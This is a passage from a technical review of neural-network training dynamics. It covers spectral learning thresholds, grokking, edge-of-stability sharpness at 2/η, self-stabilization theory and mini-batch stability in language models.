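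Extra hidden units lower the initial threshold in most cases. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026), in *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, studied networks with p units and quadratic activations that learn from a similar network with p* units. As p grows, the threshold at random initialisation tends to p*/2, which for p* = 1 equals the best algorithm's threshold of 0.5. In the wider networks, the overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the hidden directions often jumps at the threshold instead of growing from zero. These results apply only before training. In Bonnaire and colleagues' model, the late threshold was several times the initial one.

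### Delayed generalisation

Montanari and Wang use the threshold to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and its performance on new data improves only much later. In their account, the network first overfits while the weights are still orthogonal to the hidden direction. The negative outlier then slowly increases the overlap, and the gap between training and test loss closes. With 5,000 dimensions and one GeLU unit, the time to learn depended on the number of examples per dimension:

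| δ | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | no learning |
| 10 | learns after about 300 steps |
| 15 | learns after about 100 steps |
| 50 | learns quickly, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

Learning is slow just above the threshold because the outlier has barely separated from the bulk. Far above it, the network has too much data to overfit significantly.

The spectral threshold is proved for any fixed number of steps. The late threshold also depends on the assumption that the limiting dynamics converge, and its value of 6.0 is extrapolated from the early steps. The argument linking the outlier to learning is heuristic, because escape along the negative direction takes a number of steps proportional to log d, while the theorems cover only a number of steps that does not grow with d. Simulations support the link, but Montanari and Wang list its proof as an open problem, along with the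 cases of non-Gaussian inputs and networks with a few units.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate η can determine where the largest Hessian eigenvalue, called the sharpness, ends up. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent. They found that the sharpness rose until it reached the stability limit 2/η, and then stayed at or just above that value.

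They trained one network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, with interruptions, while the sharpness hovered near 200. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit of 300. With standard (Polyak) momentum β, the sharpness levelled off at (2 + 2β)/η instead.

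No theory of the Hessian at initialisation can predict this value, since 2/η depends only on the learning rate η and not on the data, the architecture or the initial weights. Such a theory can at best predict the starting sharpness. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with infinitesimally small steps, the sharpness rose about 350-fold, from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Wider networks sharpened less, which is consistent with the infinite-width limit, where the Hessian stays constant during training. The proportional-limit theory of Ben Arous and colleagues doesn't cover the edge of stability either, because its learning rate shrinks as 1/N, so 2/η grows without limit.

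Cohen and colleagues did not know why the sharpness rises, and later work mostly explains why it stops. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) derives a negative feedback loop from the cubic term in the loss's Taylor expansion, which the quadratic approximation leaves out. If the weights oscillate with amplitude u along the top eigenvector, the gradient averaged over the oscillation contains the extra term ½u²∇λ, where λ is the sharpness, so gradient descent moves towards lower sharpness. Once λ falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can rise again.

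*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves for one simple function that gradient descent ends at a point with sharpness just below 2/η. Many simple models, including matrix factorisation, also converge from sharp starting points but often end well below 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) derives a differential equation for the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out. Its solutions closely matched the long-run training of real networks. The equation describes the path of a given network, so it does not replace a theory that derives the spectrum from the architecture and the data.

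Meterez and colleagues tested whether language models, which train on mini-batches, also reach an edge of stability. They restarted a language model from saved checkpoints with different learning rates and batch sizes and recorded which combinations made a linearised version of the model diverge. With large batches, sharpness set the stability limit, as in full-batch training. With small and medium batches, training was also close to instability, but gradient noise set the limit.

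They also replaced the loss at each checkpoint with a quadratic function whose curvature is G, and continued training on that. From the checkpoint at 90 per cent of training, the quadratic predicted the decrease in loss to within 10 per cent for a further 8 to 10 per cent of the token budget. From the checkpoint at 10 per cent, it failed almost at once. A fixed G is therefore usable late in training but not early on. Even late in training, the spectrum alone does not determine stability when batches are small. For least squares with one example per batch, the largest stable learning rate depends on the fourth moments of the data, which the eigenvalues of the Hessian do not determine.
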